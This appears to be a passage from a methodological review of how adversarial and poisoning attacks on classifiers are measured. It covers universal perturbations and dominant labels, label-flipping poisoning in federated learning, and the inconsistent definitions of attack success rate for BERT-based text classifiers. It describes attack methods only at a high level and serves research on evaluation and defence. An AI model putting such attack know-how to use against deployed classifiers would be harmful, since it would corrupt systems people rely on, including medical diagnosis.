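Researchers already knew from much larger classification tasks that errors tend to gather in a few classes. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that would change a classifier's answer on most images it was added to. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested on its 50,000 validation images, 50 per class.

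Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through 10,000 training images. If an image with the current pattern added still gets its original label, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that would alter the label and adds it to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeds a size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back. It repeats this until the labels of enough images have changed, and no step favours any particular class as the new label.

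They measured success by the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added. With no pixel changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the fooling ratio on the validation images was 93.7% for the network VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19. On CaffeNet, with a limit on the pattern's overall size instead of on each pixel, a universal pattern changed 85% of labels and a random one about 10%.

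The fooling ratio counts changed labels, whether or not the original label was right. An image that the classifier already got wrong counts as fooled if it moves to another wrong class or to the right one, but not if it keeps its wrong label. If a network has a clean accuracy of 70% and a fooling ratio of 78.9%, its accuracy under attack could be anything from 0 to 51.1%. It would reach 51.1% only if the attack corrected every existing mistake, so the true figure would probably be about 20% or lower, but it can't be calculated from the fooling ratio alone.

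The fooling ratio also doesn't show which classes the misclassified images end up in. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class i to class j whenever most images of class i ended up in class j. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most of them led to the same class. The researchers call these classes dominant labels and suggest that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make it easy to move many different images into them. The arrows don't show how many images each dominant label received, because an arrow looks the same whether a class lost 26 of its 50 images or all of them.

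*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) cites this work for the statement that such perturbations generally push most examples towards a single common target. That is a stronger claim than the original finding of several dominant labels. A small replication, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Radji, 2022), also found that several labels attracted many more images than others, but images tended to stay within a broad category, with cats classified as dogs, for instance. Radji used a network with 20 classes and reached a fooling ratio of 56%.

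The share of images misclassified can vary just as much across the true classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports an average fooling rate of 46% for VGG-16 on ImageNet, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

### The dominance ratio

Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measure how concentrated the predicted labels are with a dominance ratio Dₖ, the share of all predictions that fall into the k most frequently predicted classes. In the confusion matrix, this is the sum of the k largest column totals divided by N. Without an attack, each ImageNet class receives about 0.1% of the predictions, so D₁ should be close to that value.

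They used a new method, FG-UAP, to compute universal perturbations for six convolutional networks and three vision transformers (the DeiT models), a newer type of network. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Fooling ratio | D₁ | D₃ | D₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77 | 35.18 | 53.66 | 60.64 |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53 | 82.15 | 83.71 | 84.49 |
| VGG16 | 98.45 | 93.32 | 95.43 | 95.95 |
| VGG19 | 97.77 | 93.45 | 94.28 | 94.78 |
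| ResNet50 | 96.23 | 51.24 | 82.77 | 91.64 |
| ResNet152 | 95.59 | 86.42 | 91.51 | 93.16 |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.54 | 78.10 | 81.95 | 83.29 |
| DeiT-S | 83.47 | 63.79 | 72.40 | 74.12 |
| DeiT-B | 85.58 | 79.32 | 80.44 | 81.09 |

AlexNet and VGG19 have the same fooling ratio, but VGG19 assigns 93% of the perturbed images to one class, while AlexNet assigns only 35% to its most common class. Almost 40% of AlexNet's predictions fall outside its five most common classes. Reporting more than D₁ is useful for ResNet50, because its most common class accounts for only half of the predictions, but its top three account for 83% and its top five for 92%.

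For GoogLeNet, VGG16 and VGG19, the dominant class is brain coral. VGG16 gives that label to 93.32% of the 50,000 images, or about 46,660, and at most 50 of these can show brain coral. The precision of the class is therefore at most 0.11%, although its recall may well be 100%. A report that listed only recall would make brain coral look like the only class unaffected by the attack.

A practical advantage of the dominance ratio is that it can be computed without knowing the true classes. If a classifier suddenly predicted "brain coral" for nine inputs in ten, its operator would notice without checking any labels, whereas scattered errors could go undetected for longer. But the ratio is only meaningful when compared with its clean value, which can be very high on unbalanced data. In the federated experiment, the skin-lesion model's D₁ was already about 95% before the attack and rose only to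 99%. In the chest X-ray audit, D₁ rose from 37% to 48%, and the most common prediction changed from COVID-19 to other pneumonia.

A targeted attack can have a high fooling ratio without moving most images into the target class. Ye and colleagues also ran an earlier method, DF-UAP, on VGG16 with various target classes for comparison. With class 800 as the target, it changed 93.0% of the labels and moved 81.1% of the images into that class. With class 600, it changed 92.4% of the labels but moved only 24.3% of the images into that class.

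### Averages over 1,000 classes

Accuracy can't replace the dominance ratio, and neither can macro recall on a balanced test set, where it equals accuracy. With 1,000 classes of equal size, a classifier that assigns every image to one class scores 0.1% on both, the same as random guessing does on average.

The same thing happens when an attack is incomplete. Suppose it leaves two correct answers out of 50 in every class, 2,000 in total, and spreads the 48,000 errors evenly, so that each class receives 48 images that don't belong to it. Suppose instead that one class keeps its own 50 images and also receives all the errors from the other 999 classes.

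| | Errors spread evenly | Errors in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 2,000 | 2,048 |
| Accuracy (= macro recall) | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Macro precision | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Macro F1 (mean of class F1 scores) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| D₁ | 0.1% | 96.0% |

Accuracy differs by a tenth of a point between the two cases. Macro precision distinguishes them, but it is nearly perfect in the second, because 999 classes have only two predictions each, all correct. Macro F1 is also slightly higher in the second.

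A list of 1,000 precisions or a matrix with a million cells is too large to print in a paper, but D₁, D₃ and D₅ fit in a few lines, along with the names of the classes concerned and the clean values.

### Why the errors gather

*Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) is entirely about this effect. One explanation is that the network classifies the added pattern itself as the dominant class. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the network's outputs for the image, the pattern and their sum, and concluded that universal perturbations contain the dominant features and that the images act like noise on top of them.

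*Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) extends this to attacks without a chosen target. It treats the dominant label as a "pseudo-target class" that the optimisation finds by itself, and reports that the pattern's influence on the network grows along with the fooling ratio during optimisation. Ye and colleagues' results fit this well. When they gave each of their nine networks the pattern alone, the network assigned it to the class it predicted most often for the perturbed images.

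Ye and colleagues connect the effect to neural collapse, the tendency of a thoroughly trained network to represent all images of a class almost identically in its last layers. If the representations are that similar, a pattern that moves one of them will probably move the others too. Their method pushes the representation of each perturbed image away from that of the original, and the perturbed images then gather in a common direction. The later *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes the method in the same terms. Neural collapse makes it plausible that one pattern can fool a network on most images, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them end up in one class for VGG19 and only about a third do for AlexNet, when the fooling ratios are identical.

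Newer work still uses the fooling ratio to rank methods. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports the highest fooling ratios on all five networks it attacks directly, with a gain of more than two points on GoogLeNet. That gain could come from moving more images into the dominant class or into other classes. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted universal perturbation as one that makes the network give the attacker's chosen class to a sufficiently large set of inputs. The success rate of such an attack, if it counts all inputs, is the chosen class's share of the predictions.

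### Fooling ratios with two, three or four classes

The fooling ratio is hardest to interpret when there are few classes, as in most medical tasks. If an attack makes a classifier assign every input to one class, the only labels that don't change are those of inputs already assigned to that class. For an accurate classifier with k classes of equal size, such an attack therefore has a fooling ratio of about 1 − 1/k, which is 99.9% for 1,000 classes, 75% for four and 50% for two.

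In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) attacked seven network types on three kinds of medical image. On a test set of 270 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 270 without, the fooling ratio was about 50% for VGG16 and VGG19 and between 68% and 82% for the other five. Hirano and colleagues call the VGG networks relatively robust, but their confusion matrices show that under one version of the attack VGG16 labelled most of the images as pneumonia and VGG19 labelled most of them as normal. A classifier is useless if it gives everyone the same diagnosis. Inception V3 had a fooling ratio of 81.7%, but its output still contained information about the patient because it was mostly the opposite of the right answer.

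On retina scans in four equal classes, one version of the attack had fooling ratios between 72.3% and 74.9% for all seven networks, just below the 75% that would result from putting every scan in one class. The ratios had little room to be higher, so the 83% to 90% for the same version on skin lesions doesn't show that the attack was milder on retina scans. Inception V3 labelled most retina scans as one disease, and ResNet50, under another version of the attack, labelled most as a different disease.

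In an earlier paper, *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases from chest X-ray*, the group (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) used "fooling rate" to mean the share of images whose predicted label differs from the true class. This is the ordinary error rate, which is above zero even without an attack. They tested two versions of COVID-Net, an openly available network, on 100 normal images, 100 of other pneumonia and 31 of COVID-19. Accuracy without an attack was 92.6% and 94.4%. With the stronger perturbations, the error rates were 87.4% and 85.7%, and both networks labelled almost all the normal and other pneumonia images as COVID-19. A network that gave that label to all 231 images would be wrong on 200 of them (86.6%), and its recall for COVID-19 would be 100% and its precision 13%.

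Hirano and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 became dominant because it was rare. Only 152 of the 13,569 training images showed it, and an attack that tries to change as many labels as possible does best by moving every image to the rarest class. They add that training gave extra weight to errors on COVID-19, which may have made the networks more likely to predict it. The 2021 results on skin lesions also suggest that rarity matters, since Inception V3 assigned most of the images to actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma, two of the rare classes. But dominant classes also appeared on the balanced retina scans, so rarity can at most explain which class becomes dominant in some cases.

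The 2021 paper also shows that a falling fooling ratio can make a defence appear to work. Hirano and colleagues retrained the chest X-ray model on perturbed images in five rounds, computing a new perturbation each time. The fooling ratio fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but by the fifth round the model labelled most of the perturbed X-rays as normal, including those of patients with pneumonia.

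## A federated image classifier that lost one class

Universal perturbations move images from many classes into a few, but a poisoning attack can ruin a classifier's performance on one class while leaving its performance on the others unchanged or even slightly better. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*.

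In federated learning, the joint training that the skin-lesion experiment also used, the server receives the participants' trained models but not their data. This helps privacy, but the server can't check whether anyone's labels are right.

Tolpegin and colleagues used two public image collections, CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing). They divided the training images of each at random among 50 simulated participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five participants. Some of the 50 were malicious and had relabelled all their images of one class (the source class) as another (the target class). They otherwise trained as instructed, and didn't need to know anything about the model or the other participants' data.

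When 40% of participants relabelled dogs as cats, recall for dogs fell to 0%, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. These figures are averages over ten runs, as are the losses of source-class recall below, which are given in percentage points.

| Malicious participants | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → cat | 0 | 3.21 | 7.92 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
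| Trouser → dress | 0.12 | 0.42 | 2.27 | 2.41 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | −1 | 2.19 | 7.34 | 9.81 | 19.9 | 39 | 43.4 |

The loss in recall for dogs stops at 69.2 points because the clean model's recall for that class was 69.2%, so it had fallen to zero. The loss for trousers stayed small up to a malicious share of 20%, where it was 2 points, but reached 40 points at a share of 30%.

The results don't suggest that classes the clean model already confuses are the easiest targets. The clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet when 40% of participants relabelled airplanes as birds, airplanes lost 73 points of recall, slightly more than dogs did.

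### 692 dogs lost, 302 other images gained

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them dogs. Accuracy is the average of the class recalls weighted by class size, so a 69.2-point drop in dog recall should by itself lower accuracy by 6.9 points. The reported drop in accuracy is only 3.9 points, so recall on the other nine classes must have risen by a total of about 30 points.

In images, the clean model got 7,830 right and the poisoned one 7,440, a loss of 390. Since 692 dogs were lost, about 302 images of other classes must have gone from wrong to right. Accuracy on those nine classes rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. (This is arithmetic from the published averages, and rounding leaves a doubt of about ten images.)

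Tolpegin and colleagues write that changes in source-class recall make up the vast majority of the decrease in accuracy, but the loss on dogs was larger than the whole decrease. They plot accuracy against source-class recall on a scale of 1 to 10, which would be the ratio of the drop in accuracy to the drop in recall if the ten classes were equal in size and nothing else changed. At 40% malicious participants, the ratio was about 1 to 18.

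A second set of results gives the changes in recall for the source class, the target class and the other eight classes added together. Apparently 10% of participants were malicious, the default in these experiments. The last column is the change in accuracy, calculated from the other three columns. All figures are in percentage points.

| Relabelling | Source class | Target class | Other eight, summed | Implied accuracy |
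|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 | −0.44 |
| Automobile → truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | −0.38 |
| Dog → cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | −0.30 |
| Trouser → dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Coat → shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | −0.75 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | −0.61 |

The target class gained recall every time. For dogs and cats, the gains offset about half of the loss, so a six-point fall in recall for dogs would have lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. If the gains were divided the same way with 40% of participants malicious, recall for cats alone rose by 28 to 29 points.

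The sums for the other eight classes are small, and Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that these classes were "relatively unimpacted". That is probably right, but the sums can't establish it, because a five-point gain in one class would cancel a five-point loss in another. Separate figures for the eight classes would have shown whether any of them changed much.

### Higher recall and lower precision for cats

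An attack on dogs can increase the number of cats classified correctly, because a model that rarely predicts "dog" can't mistake many cats for dogs. The cats it used to mislabel as dogs now get another label, often "cat". Training on dogs labelled as cats also makes the model more likely to predict "cat" for any ambiguous image, and some of those images are cats.

The size of this gain depends on how often the clean model wrongly predicted the source class, which its precision for that class would show, but Tolpegin and colleagues don't report precision. If precision for dogs was about the same as recall, the clean model labelled about 308 images of other classes as dogs. Those images could account for the gain of 302 if the poisoned model classified nearly all of them correctly.

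In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious participants relabelled sketches of circles as donuts. The clean model was 97.62% accurate on 5,000 images, 500 of them circles. When all ten participants were malicious, the model labelled 97.8% of the circles as donuts. The paper gives an expected loss of 9.78 points of accuracy from this, and the observed loss was 9.70. The clean model had misclassified only 119 images, so there was almost nothing to offset the loss. The same attack on one class can therefore lower a weak model's accuracy less than a strong model's.

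The poisoned CIFAR-10 model has higher recall for cats, but it also labels many dogs as cats, so the gain doesn't mean that it became better at identifying cats. The clean model labelled 200 dogs as cats and recognised 692 as dogs. If the poisoned model labelled all of these as cats, it mislabelled 892 dogs. Even if it also recognised all 1,000 cats, its precision for the class could then be no higher than 1,000/1,892, or 53%. A user who searched a photo collection for cats would find more of them than before, along with nearly as many dogs.

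This is only an estimate, because Tolpegin and colleagues count how many dogs became cats for the clean model but not for the attacked one. They infer from the recalls that the attack sends source images to the target class. The inference is reasonable, but a recall of 0% shows only that no dogs were labelled "dog". An attack success rate, here the share of dogs labelled as cats, would have tested the inference directly.

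### Macro recall and larger numbers of classes

Macro recall would show the loss no more clearly than accuracy does, because the two are equal when all ten classes are the same size. Both fall from 78.3% to 74.4%. The lowest class recall and the geometric mean of the class recalls would each fall to zero.

The effect on accuracy shrinks further as the number of classes grows. The table shows how much accuracy would fall if one class lost 69.2 points and all classes were the same size, first with no change in the other classes and then with the other classes offsetting the same share of the loss as in the dog experiment.

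| Number of classes | Accuracy lost, no gains elsewhere | Accuracy lost, same relative gains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 0.69 points | 0.39 points |
| 1,000 | 0.07 points | 0.04 points |

An accuracy near 78% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points. With 100 classes, the complete loss of one would therefore lower accuracy by about as much as the ordinary uncertainty of the score, and with 1,000 classes the drop would be too small to notice. Tolpegin and colleagues say that targeted attacks become much stealthier on data with 100 or more classes, although they didn't run an experiment on such data. The recall of the attacked class would still fall by 69.2 points, however many classes there were.

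### Recall in the last round

Even source-class recall can mislead if a paper reports it only once, at the end of training. In experiments where the poisoning began at round 75, Tolpegin and colleagues compared final models by whether the server had selected a malicious participant in the last round. Recall for dogs was 57.5% when it had and 73.1% when it hadn't. For coats relabelled as shirts, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%.

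If five of the 50 participants are malicious, a random draw of five has a 42% chance of including at least one of them. An average over several runs then mixes badly damaged models with nearly intact ones, and may not be typical of either. This could also explain why the loss for dogs at 10% is 7.92 points in one of the paper's tables and 6.12 in another. But the paper gives 1.45 points as the largest standard deviation of source-class recall in the second table, which seems too small for differences this large between runs. Perhaps those figures average over several rounds.

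The damage could also disappear quickly. When malicious participants took part only before round 75, the final models had roughly the same recall as models trained without poisoning. When three or four more malicious participants joined from one round to the next, source-class recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when they left. A report that plots source-class recall over the last rounds is therefore much more useful than one that gives only the final figure.

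The number of malicious participants can be misleading too. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, each participant had a random share of the data, so 40% of participants held about 40% of the dog images. In *Federated Art Chase*, participants had different mixtures of classes. Five malicious participants out of ten had no effect in one run because they held only 21% of the circle images. In another run, three malicious participants held 64% of the circle images and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 12.6%. A report should therefore give the share of source-class examples that carry the wrong label.

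### How later defences measure success

Tolpegin and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the server looks only at the parameters connected to the output for the suspected source class. In their plots, updates from malicious participants form a separate cluster, even when only 2% of participants are malicious. They don't report the recall of dogs with that cluster excluded.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* why these parameters are informative. Honest participants train the model to label dogs as dogs, while malicious ones train it to label them as cats, so their updates conflict most at the outputs for those two classes. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an effective defence must do well on test error, overall accuracy, source-class accuracy (recall), attack success rate and the stability of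 source-class accuracy during training.

One of their experiments shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough to judge a defence by. Each participant had handwritten digits of a single class, and the attackers relabelled sevens as ones. A defence that takes the median of the participants' parameters instead of the mean had an attack success rate of 0% in most settings, but did poorly on accuracy or test error. The model avoided labelling sevens as ones, but it didn't classify sevens, or digits in general, well.

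Papers from 2025 and 2026 are inconsistent in what they report, although some attacks clearly call for per-class figures. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* (Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts electrical signals into 17 classes. The paper tests attacks meant to lower overall accuracy and attacks meant to hide particular types of disturbance. If the classes were equal in size, losing one completely would lower overall accuracy by less than six percentage points, so a report on the second kind of attack needs the recall of the hidden class.

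Some papers report both the attack success rate and overall accuracy. *Federated Art Chase* tests FLTrust, a defence in which the server trains on a small set of correctly labelled data and gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. With three malicious participants, FLTrust lowered the attack success rate from 12.6% to 0.8% and raised accuracy from 96.48% to 97.64%. Both measures improved, but the change in attack success rate was about ten times larger in percentage points. *Lightweight ECC-Based Self-Healing Federated Learning Framework for Secure IIoT Networks* also reports both measures, as does the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) in its summary of defences that filter out suspicious updates.

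Many papers give only overall scores, which matters more for some attacks than for others. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy, test error and the server's computing time for an attack in which 40% of participants swap the labels of all ten classes in pairs, such as zeros with ones. Accuracy is a sensible measure here because the attack targets every class, so a failure in one class is not averaged with nine unaffected ones. On evenly distributed digits, accuracy averaged over all training rounds was 51.85% without a defence and 97.06% with the paper's own, while four older defences reached about 97.4%. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining gap of 0.4 points is spread over all digits or comes from one digit losing four points of recall.

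With FoolsGold, another defence in the same comparison, the model's accuracy was 0.36%. A model that gave every image the same label would get about 10% right, so this model can't have collapsed to a single label. It had most likely learned the swapped labels almost perfectly, but confirming that would require a confusion matrix.

Accuracy alone is sometimes enough to show that an attack affected more than one class. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) reports that label flipping by half of the participants lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 89.23% to 38.16% when the server simply averaged the updates. Each class can account for at most ten points, so the loss of 51 points must involve at least six classes. With the paper's defence, accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 88.67%. That difference is smaller than the standard deviations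 over three runs, but a loss of about two points in one class's recall would produce the same drop.

*BRFID* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, relies mainly on the stability of global accuracy, which was 99.96% before the attack. One of the three participants flipped labels. At a flip rate of 60%, the accuracy of that participant's own model fell to 84.33%, while the joint model's accuracy stayed stable. That stability is good evidence against widespread damage, but not against the loss of a small class.

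Dilution is a smaller problem with only two classes, provided neither is rare, but a single score can still hide which errors increased. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection* describes label flipping as an attempt to make the detector miss more anomalies, but compares defences by F1, which also falls when false alarms increase. *BCFL-DAI-PUB*, on credit risk, measures how far the area under the curve (AUC) falls during the attack and how many rounds it takes to recover. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It doesn't show how many risky borrowers the model would miss at the threshold a lender uses.

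## Sentiment classifiers and the inputs an attack success rate counts

Several of the federated-learning papers report an attack success rate beside accuracy, but researchers often differ on which inputs the rate counts. One example is *destroR* (2025), a project on attacking classifiers of Bangla text that was also a bachelor's thesis at BRAC University in Bangladesh. It covers five language models, four datasets and five attacks. The classifiers label a text as positive, negative or neutral, and the attacks rewrite the text to try to change its label without changing its meaning.

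### A macro F1 of 100% before the attack

One experiment attacked a sentiment classifier built on BanglaBERT, a language model trained on Bangla. It used an internal and an external dataset, and rewrote the text by paraphrasing it, translating it into another language and back, or replacing single words. The number of successes in the table below can be calculated from the other figures.

| Attack | Dataset | Texts | ASR | Successes | Macro F1 after |
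|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | External | 304 | 12.83% | 39 | 82% |
| Paraphrase | Internal | 344 | 13.37% | 46 | 78% |
| Back-translation | External | 304 | 17.76% | 54 | 78% |
| Back-translation | Internal | 72 | 13.89% | 10 | 77% |
| Word replacement | External | 160 | 25.63% | 41 | 63% |
| Word replacement | Internal | 190 | 30.53% | 58 | 60% |

Macro F1 before the attack was 100% in all six rows because the researchers attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. They remark that a text it already got wrong could count as a passed attack, but the starting score shows that the table leaves these texts out.

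Readers therefore need another source for the clean accuracy, which greatly affects how many errors a user would see. Suppose it was 80%, so that the 304 external texts were the ones the classifier got right out of 380. The paraphrase attack would add 39 errors to the 76 the classifier made from the start, so it would be wrong on 30% of all texts, while the ASR would still be 12.8%.

The drop in macro F1 was larger than the ASR in every row. For paraphrases of the internal texts, macro F1 fell by 22 points, while the ASR was 13.4%. If the three classes were equal in size, 46 errors among 344 texts would leave macro F1 at 85% or more, however the errors were distributed. The score of 78% means that the classes are unequal and a small one did much worse than the rest. Macro F1 doesn't show whether that class was the neutral one.

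The numbers of texts are odd as well. The classifier is the same in all six rows, so the number of internal texts it gets right should not depend on the attack, yet it ranges from 72 to 344. Either the attacks ran on different samples, or the rows count rewritten texts and some attacks produced more of them per original. In both cases the success rates describe different sets of inputs. (The rate for 72 texts also has a standard error of about four points.)

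### Three success rates from the same 200 reviews

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of attacks on text classifiers, describes a test on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 157 right and 43 wrong. The library attacked only the 157 and succeeded on 128, which left 29 correct. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 14.5%. Published definitions of ASR would turn these counts into three different rates:

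| What the rate counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All errors after the attack, among all inputs | 171/200 | 85.5% |
| New errors, among inputs that were right before | 128/157 | 81.5% |
| New errors, among all inputs | 128/200 | 64.0% |

*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) calculates attack success rate (ASR) by dividing the number of examples misclassified after the attack by the total number of benign examples. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all samples and treats the result as giving the same information as robust accuracy. Under this definition, ASR is 1 minus accuracy under attack.

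TextAttack itself reports 81.5%. *SoundBreak* (2026), on attacks through sound, also counts only inputs that the model got right before the attack, so that the model's existing mistakes don't inflate the rate. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers ASR to robust accuracy for a similar reason, since robust accuracy also depends on the model's accuracy without an attack.

The 64% is the fall in accuracy, which *TextDecepter* (2020) calls the attack success rate. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the number of adversarial examples by all sampled texts, which gives the same result if texts the model already misclassified don't count as adversarial examples. The "accuracy before attack" it lists is the mean of the model's prediction scores (its average confidence), so using it to convert one success rate into another would give a wrong answer.

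Readers can't tell from the name alone which definition applies. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar target recognition, uses both "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" for the rate of new errors among inputs the classifier got right before the attack, and cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for "fooling rate". But their fooling ratio is not limited to those inputs. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), an influential paper on attacking text classifiers, avoids the problem by reporting and comparing accuracy before and after the attack.

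### From accuracy to ASR and back

From here on, ASR means new errors among inputs that were right before, unless stated otherwise. Let A be clean accuracy, A′ accuracy under attack, and r the share of all inputs that go from wrong to right. The correct answers after the attack consist of those that survived it and those that it happened to correct:

A′ = A × (1 − ASR) + r

Solving for the success rate gives

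ASR = 1 − (A′ − r) / A

If the inputs that the model misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, r is zero and ASR = 1 − A′/A. For the film reviews, that is 1 − 14.5/78.5 = 81.5%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give the same relation as A′ = A × (1 − ASR) in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. It holds exactly in their experiments because they attack only the images that the model classifies correctly and count all others as wrong.

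It can fail when an attack affects every input. In the invented example at the start, attack 1 lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 80%, so the short formula gives an ASR of 12.6%. But the classifier lost all 155 correct answers in classes B and C, or 16.9% of its original 915, and gained 40 in class A. When r is above zero, the short formula always underestimates the ASR.

When r is zero, the rate for all errors exceeds the rate for new errors by (1 − A) × (1 − ASR). This gap can't be larger than the clean error rate, and it shrinks as the attack gets stronger. A reader can safely ignore it for a model with 99% clean accuracy, but it may be most of the reported figure when both the model and the attack are weak. For example, if the rate counts all errors, an attack that does nothing has an ASR of 40% on a model with 60% accuracy.

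### A lower ASR can go with lower accuracy

Take two invented models tested on the same 1,000 inputs:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | All errors, among all inputs | New errors, among inputs right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Model Y | 60% | 36% | 64% | 40% |

Model Y has the lower ASR, but it is also less accurate under attack. X is therefore the better choice for someone who expects attacks on any input, and the relevant measure is accuracy under attack (or all errors as a share of all inputs). The ASR of 40% instead measures how likely the attack is to overturn a correct answer, which is a sensible way to study an attack. If several attacks run on the same model and inputs, they rank in the same order under both definitions, as long as r is zero.

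Comparing two models by attack success rate (ASR) is harder, because each model's ASR counts only the inputs that model classifies correctly. Suppose model Y classifies 600 inputs correctly, and model X classifies those 600 and another 300 correctly. The additional 300 may be difficult cases that X easily misclassifies after a small change. If an attack succeeds against X on 180 of the shared inputs and 270 of the others, X's ASR is 30% on the shared inputs, 90% on the rest and 50% overall. If Y's ASR is between 30% and 50%, X is more robust on the shared inputs even though its overall ASR is higher. A paper comparing models can remove this effect by also reporting ASR on the inputs that all of them classify correctly.

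A classifier that gives every input the same label has an attack success rate of 0% under any evasion attack, because no change to the input changes the label. A low rate may mean that the classifier has collapsed to a single label, and readers can rule this out only from its results on clean inputs.

The larger benchmark in *destroR* ranks models by attack success rate. All of the models had been trained further on attacked texts, which is called adversarial training. The strongest attack, a word-substitution method called BAE, succeeded 54.2% of the time on average. It succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT. The researchers conclude that MuRIL is markedly more robust.

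That conclusion would probably hold for accuracy under attack too. MuRIL keeps 59.8% of its correct answers and BanglishBERT 35.8%, so BanglishBERT would need a clean accuracy 1.67 times as high to draw level. But BanglaBERT and IndicBERTv2 have success rates of 58.6% and 57.7%, and there a clean accuracy about 2% higher in relative terms would be enough to reverse the order. (These conversions are approximate, because the published rates are averages over four datasets and three training methods.)

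The same caution applies to defences. Training on all kinds of attacked text instead of paraphrases alone lowered the ASR of BAE from 56.2% to 51.7%. If it also lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 72.5%, accuracy under attack would not have improved. The researchers trained each model with one random seed. They say they are still comparing these models with ones that had no such training, so their figures compare the defences with one another but do not show how much any of them helped.

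### Success rates for single classes

For one class, clean accuracy becomes clean recall. The share of errors after the attack is 1 minus recall under attack, and the share of new errors is 1 minus the ratio of recall under attack to clean recall, provided that inputs that were wrong stay wrong. Gabriel and Yusuf's chest X-rays, with 50 images per class, show that the choice can change which class looks most vulnerable:

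| Class | Correct, clean → attacked | All errors, among all images | New errors, among images right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 50 → 36 | 28% | 28% |
| Other pneumonia | 45 → 35 | 30% | 22% |
| Normal | 39 → 21 | 58% | 46% |

The model does slightly worse on other pneumonia than on COVID-19 by the first measure and better by the second, because it misclassified five pneumonia images before the attack. A patient would care about the first measure, while someone investigating what the attack did would want the second.

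The overall ASR is an average of the class rates, weighted by how many inputs of each class the model classified correctly before the attack. A class that the clean model rarely classifies correctly therefore has little effect on the overall ASR, even if the class is large. *SAIPAS* instead computes the rate for each class and takes the macro average.

A macro average can exaggerate an attack's success. For the poisoned skin-lesion model, the success rate is undefined (0/0) in three of the seven classes and 100% in two others, in one of which the clean model had classified only one image correctly. The mean over the four classes with a defined rate is at least 66%, but the known losses are only 2.2% of the clean model's correct answers. For the dominant class, where recall rose, the short formula gives a negative success rate.

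Recalls alone often don't determine the ASR. In the invented example, attack 2 lowered the number of correct C inputs from 35 to 31. If no wrong input became right, the ASR for C is 4/35, or 11%. But if all 15 C inputs that were wrong before became right, the classifier lost 19 of its original 35 correct answers, and the ASR is 54%. A paper can resolve this ambiguity by reporting how many inputs of each class went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.

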